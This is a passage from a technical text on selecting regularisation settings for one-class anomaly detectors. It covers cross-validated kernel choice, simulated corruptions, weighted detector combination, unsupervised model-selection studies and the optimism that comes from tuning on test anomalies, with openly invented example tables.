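2. Start with the widest kernel and measure the average rejection rate on held-out normal data by cross-validation.
3. Narrow the kernel and repeat until the rejection rate reaches f + 2√(f(1 − f)/n), where n is the number of normal examples.

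The second term in the limit allows for chance. With f = 5% and 1,000 examples, the limit is 6.4%. Suppose kernels of width 8, 4, 2 and 1 reject 4.9%, 5.3%, 6.1% and 9.8% of the held-out inputs. Width 2 is the narrowest consistent kernel, but by default the program selects width 1, the first that fails the test. A user who wants a consistent detector has to change an option.

The rule detects the overfitting that the ν-property cannot reveal. In the earlier example with normal values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a kernel width of 0.5, no training point lay outside the boundary. But a detector trained on four of the values rejects the one held out.

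The rule chooses the weakest regularisation that the normal data allow, on the assumption that the narrowest reliable boundary is also the best at catching anomalies. This is risky when the training data are contaminated. If the same error occurs many times, copies of it will appear in both the training and held-out parts, and a narrow boundary can enclose them and still pass the test. Neighbouring video frames cause a similar problem, because a held-out frame may be almost identical to a training frame. Holding out whole recordings instead of single frames would make the test stricter.

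### A worked selection with simulated noise

A builder who knows roughly what faults to expect can simulate them by corrupting held-out normal images, much as was done to create CIFAR-10-C. The builder then chooses the regularisation strength at which the detector catches the most corrupted images for a fixed false-alarm rate. The detector still trains only on normal data, but the choice of regularisation strength now depends on simulated anomalies.

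Suppose the builder has 5,000 normal images and has already fixed the kernel width of an OCSVM. They train five detectors on 3,000 of the images, each with a different value of ν, and measure false alarms on another 1,000. They then reset each detector's threshold to flag exactly 50 of those 1,000, and test the detectors on copies with mild noise or blur. The numbers in the table are invented.

| ν | False alarms, original threshold | Noise detected, original threshold | Noise detected, threshold reset to 5% | Blur detected, threshold reset to 5% |
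|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 55% | 53% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 10.7% | 70% | 58% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 20.9% | 78% | 57% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 50.4% | 91% | 44% | 29% |

When every detector has the same false-alarm rate, ν = 0.10 and 0.20 are the best values for detecting noise, and ν = 0.50 is the worst. Choosing ν by false alarms alone would give 0.01, while choosing it by detection at the original threshold would give 0.50, which flags half of all normal images.

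The difference between 58% and 57% is too small to matter with 1,000 images, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Blur separates the two settings more clearly, so the builder chooses ν = 0.20. They keep the reset threshold, because the original one would raise false alarms on about a fifth of normal images.

The builder runs the final check on the last 1,000 images. The chosen detector flags 53 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, and detects 55% of the noisy copies. The small drop from 57% is unsurprising, because the builder picked this setting partly for its good results on the earlier images. If the results were much worse and the builder tried another ν, they would need new images for the next check.

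This method fails if the real faults differ from the simulated ones. For example, a setting chosen only for noise might do badly on blur. The builder can test for this by leaving out one kind of damage, such as darkening, when choosing the setting and using it only in the final check. Very heavy noise may be so easy to detect that every setting scores 100%, so the most useful severity is the one at which the guarded model begins to make more mistakes.

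### Averaging detectors instead of choosing one

Another approach is to train detectors with several regularisation strengths and average their anomaly scores. The raw scores may have very different scales, so the builder first converts each to a common scale, such as the share of held-out normal inputs that score lower. The average then needs its own threshold. Averaging works best when the detectors make different mistakes. If they all use an embedding that has lost the signs of damage, averaging cannot recover those signs, and if most of the strengths are poor choices, their scores will outweigh those from the good one.

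Nourmohammadi and Arashloo (2023), in *ℓp-Norm Constrained One-Class Classifier Combination*, learn how much weight to give each detector. Their scores are higher for normal inputs. If sᵢ lists all the detectors' scores for training input i and ω lists the weights, training solves

minimise Σ max(0, 1 − ⟨sᵢ, ω⟩)

subject to ‖ω‖ₚ ≤ 1,

where ‖ω‖ₚ = (Σ |ωⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p) and p is at least 1. The loss is zero once an input's combined score reaches 1. The setting p controls how evenly the weight is spread.

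For example, if three detectors give every training input scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 respectively, the combined score stays below 1 for every permitted ω. The best weights are then proportional to the scores raised to the power 1/(p − 1).

| p | Weight of detector 1 | Weight of detector 2 | Weight of detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32/31 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/3 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
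| 4 | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

A p near 1 selects a single detector, and a very large p gives an ordinary average. At p = 2, the method corresponds to a linear support vector machine. A larger p regularises the combination by preventing it from relying on one detector, but does not change each detector's own regularisation.

Weights trained on normal data alone can favour a detector that does not separate normal inputs from corrupted ones. In the example, Detector 1 receives the most weight because it gives normal inputs the highest scores, but it might score corrupted inputs just as highly. Nourmohammadi and Arashloo first put the scores on a common scale, which limits the problem but cannot show which detector separates the two kinds of input.

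One experiment combined four detectors, including SVDD and a mixture of Gaussians, on ten small datasets such as measurements of banknotes and wines. With training on normal data alone, the average AUROC was 0.879 both with p fixed at 2 and with equal weights, and 0.900 with p chosen separately for each dataset. The best single detector averaged 0.844. Equal weights thus gave more than half of the total improvement over the best single detector, without requiring a choice of p.

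The extra gain from adjusting p is less certain, because the validation sets used to choose p contained half of the available anomalies. The detectors also differed in type as well as regularisation strength, and the anomalies came from other classes. Averaging over several values of ν may therefore improve the detection of corrupted images, but this is an inference.

### How well does selection without labels work?

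Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested seven ways of choosing a detector without labels. They trained 297 versions of eight detectors on each of 39 datasets and used the labels only to judge the choices. The 297 versions included 36 OCSVMs, combining nine values of ν from 0.1 to 0.9 with four kernels. They later published the work as *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*.

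Three of the strategies were designed for this task and evaluate each detector separately. One checks whether the points with high anomaly scores are easy to separate from the rest. Another measures how tightly the scores of apparently normal points cluster, and the third measures how clearly the scores divide into two groups. None did significantly better than choosing a detector at random, even though Ma and colleagues supplied the third with the true number of anomalies.

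The other four strategies favour detectors whose rankings agree with those of many others. They did significantly better than random choice, but no better than an isolation forest with randomly chosen settings. Agreement can also be misleading, because the pool contained 81 isolation forests and only seven versions of some other detectors. A detector could therefore agree with many others just because many of them were similar to it.

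These results do not carry over directly to one-class classification, because the study used unlabelled mixtures of normal and anomalous points as training data. Someone with clean normal data can at least measure false alarms. Still, the study gives reason to distrust a score of detector quality that has not been tested against real anomalies, even if it seems plausible.

Results from earlier tasks can partly replace missing labels. *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, 2021) introduced MetaOD, which records the performance of many detectors on past datasets with known anomalies and uses those records to choose a detector for a new dataset. It selects from more than 300 candidates in less than a second. A company with many cameras could likewise choose ν for a new camera using faults recorded on the old ones, but this would work only if the cameras and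 their faults were alike.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested a selection method that needs no anomalies, and it also did well. They used it to choose between types of detector for unfamiliar classes, so their result does not show how to choose ν for corrupted images.

### When researchers tune on the test anomalies

Many published results come from detectors whose settings were chosen using anomalies. This avoids the selection problem, but it can make a detector look better than it would be in use.

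Choosing the regularisation strength with the highest test score can overstate performance through luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.80, but a small test set gives each measurement an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 20 measurements will average about 0.856, so reporting it would show a false improvement. With five settings, the highest would average about 0.835. Methods with more settings to tune therefore gain an unfair advantage. The inflation is usually smaller than this because all the settings share the same test data, which makes their errors correlated.

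A separate validation set removes this effect, but the setting is still chosen with advance knowledge of the anomalies. If the validation and test anomalies come from the same classes, the chosen setting may suit those classes particularly well. This may have contributed to the gain that Béthune and colleagues reported when they tuned OCSDF's margin separately for each CIFAR-10 class.

In Tax and Duin's texture experiment with 160 features, the average error was 23.4% when they chose the settings with artificial outliers and 10.1% with the best hand-chosen settings, which they could identify only by testing on the real foreign texture. Part of this gap may come from the threshold, because the hand-chosen detector raised false alarms on 16.7% of normal patches, compared with 4.9% for the detector chosen with artificial outliers. Comparing the detectors at the same false-alarm rate would show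 how much of the gap came from ν and the kernel width.

A stricter test leaves out one kind of anomaly until the end. Nourmohammadi and Arashloo did this with manipulated videos of faces, training their combination on genuine videos and labelled examples of four kinds of forgery, then testing it on a fifth. On low-quality videos, the AUROC was 0.992 for one unseen kind of forgery but only 0.738 for another, so good results on one new kind did not guarantee good results on the next.
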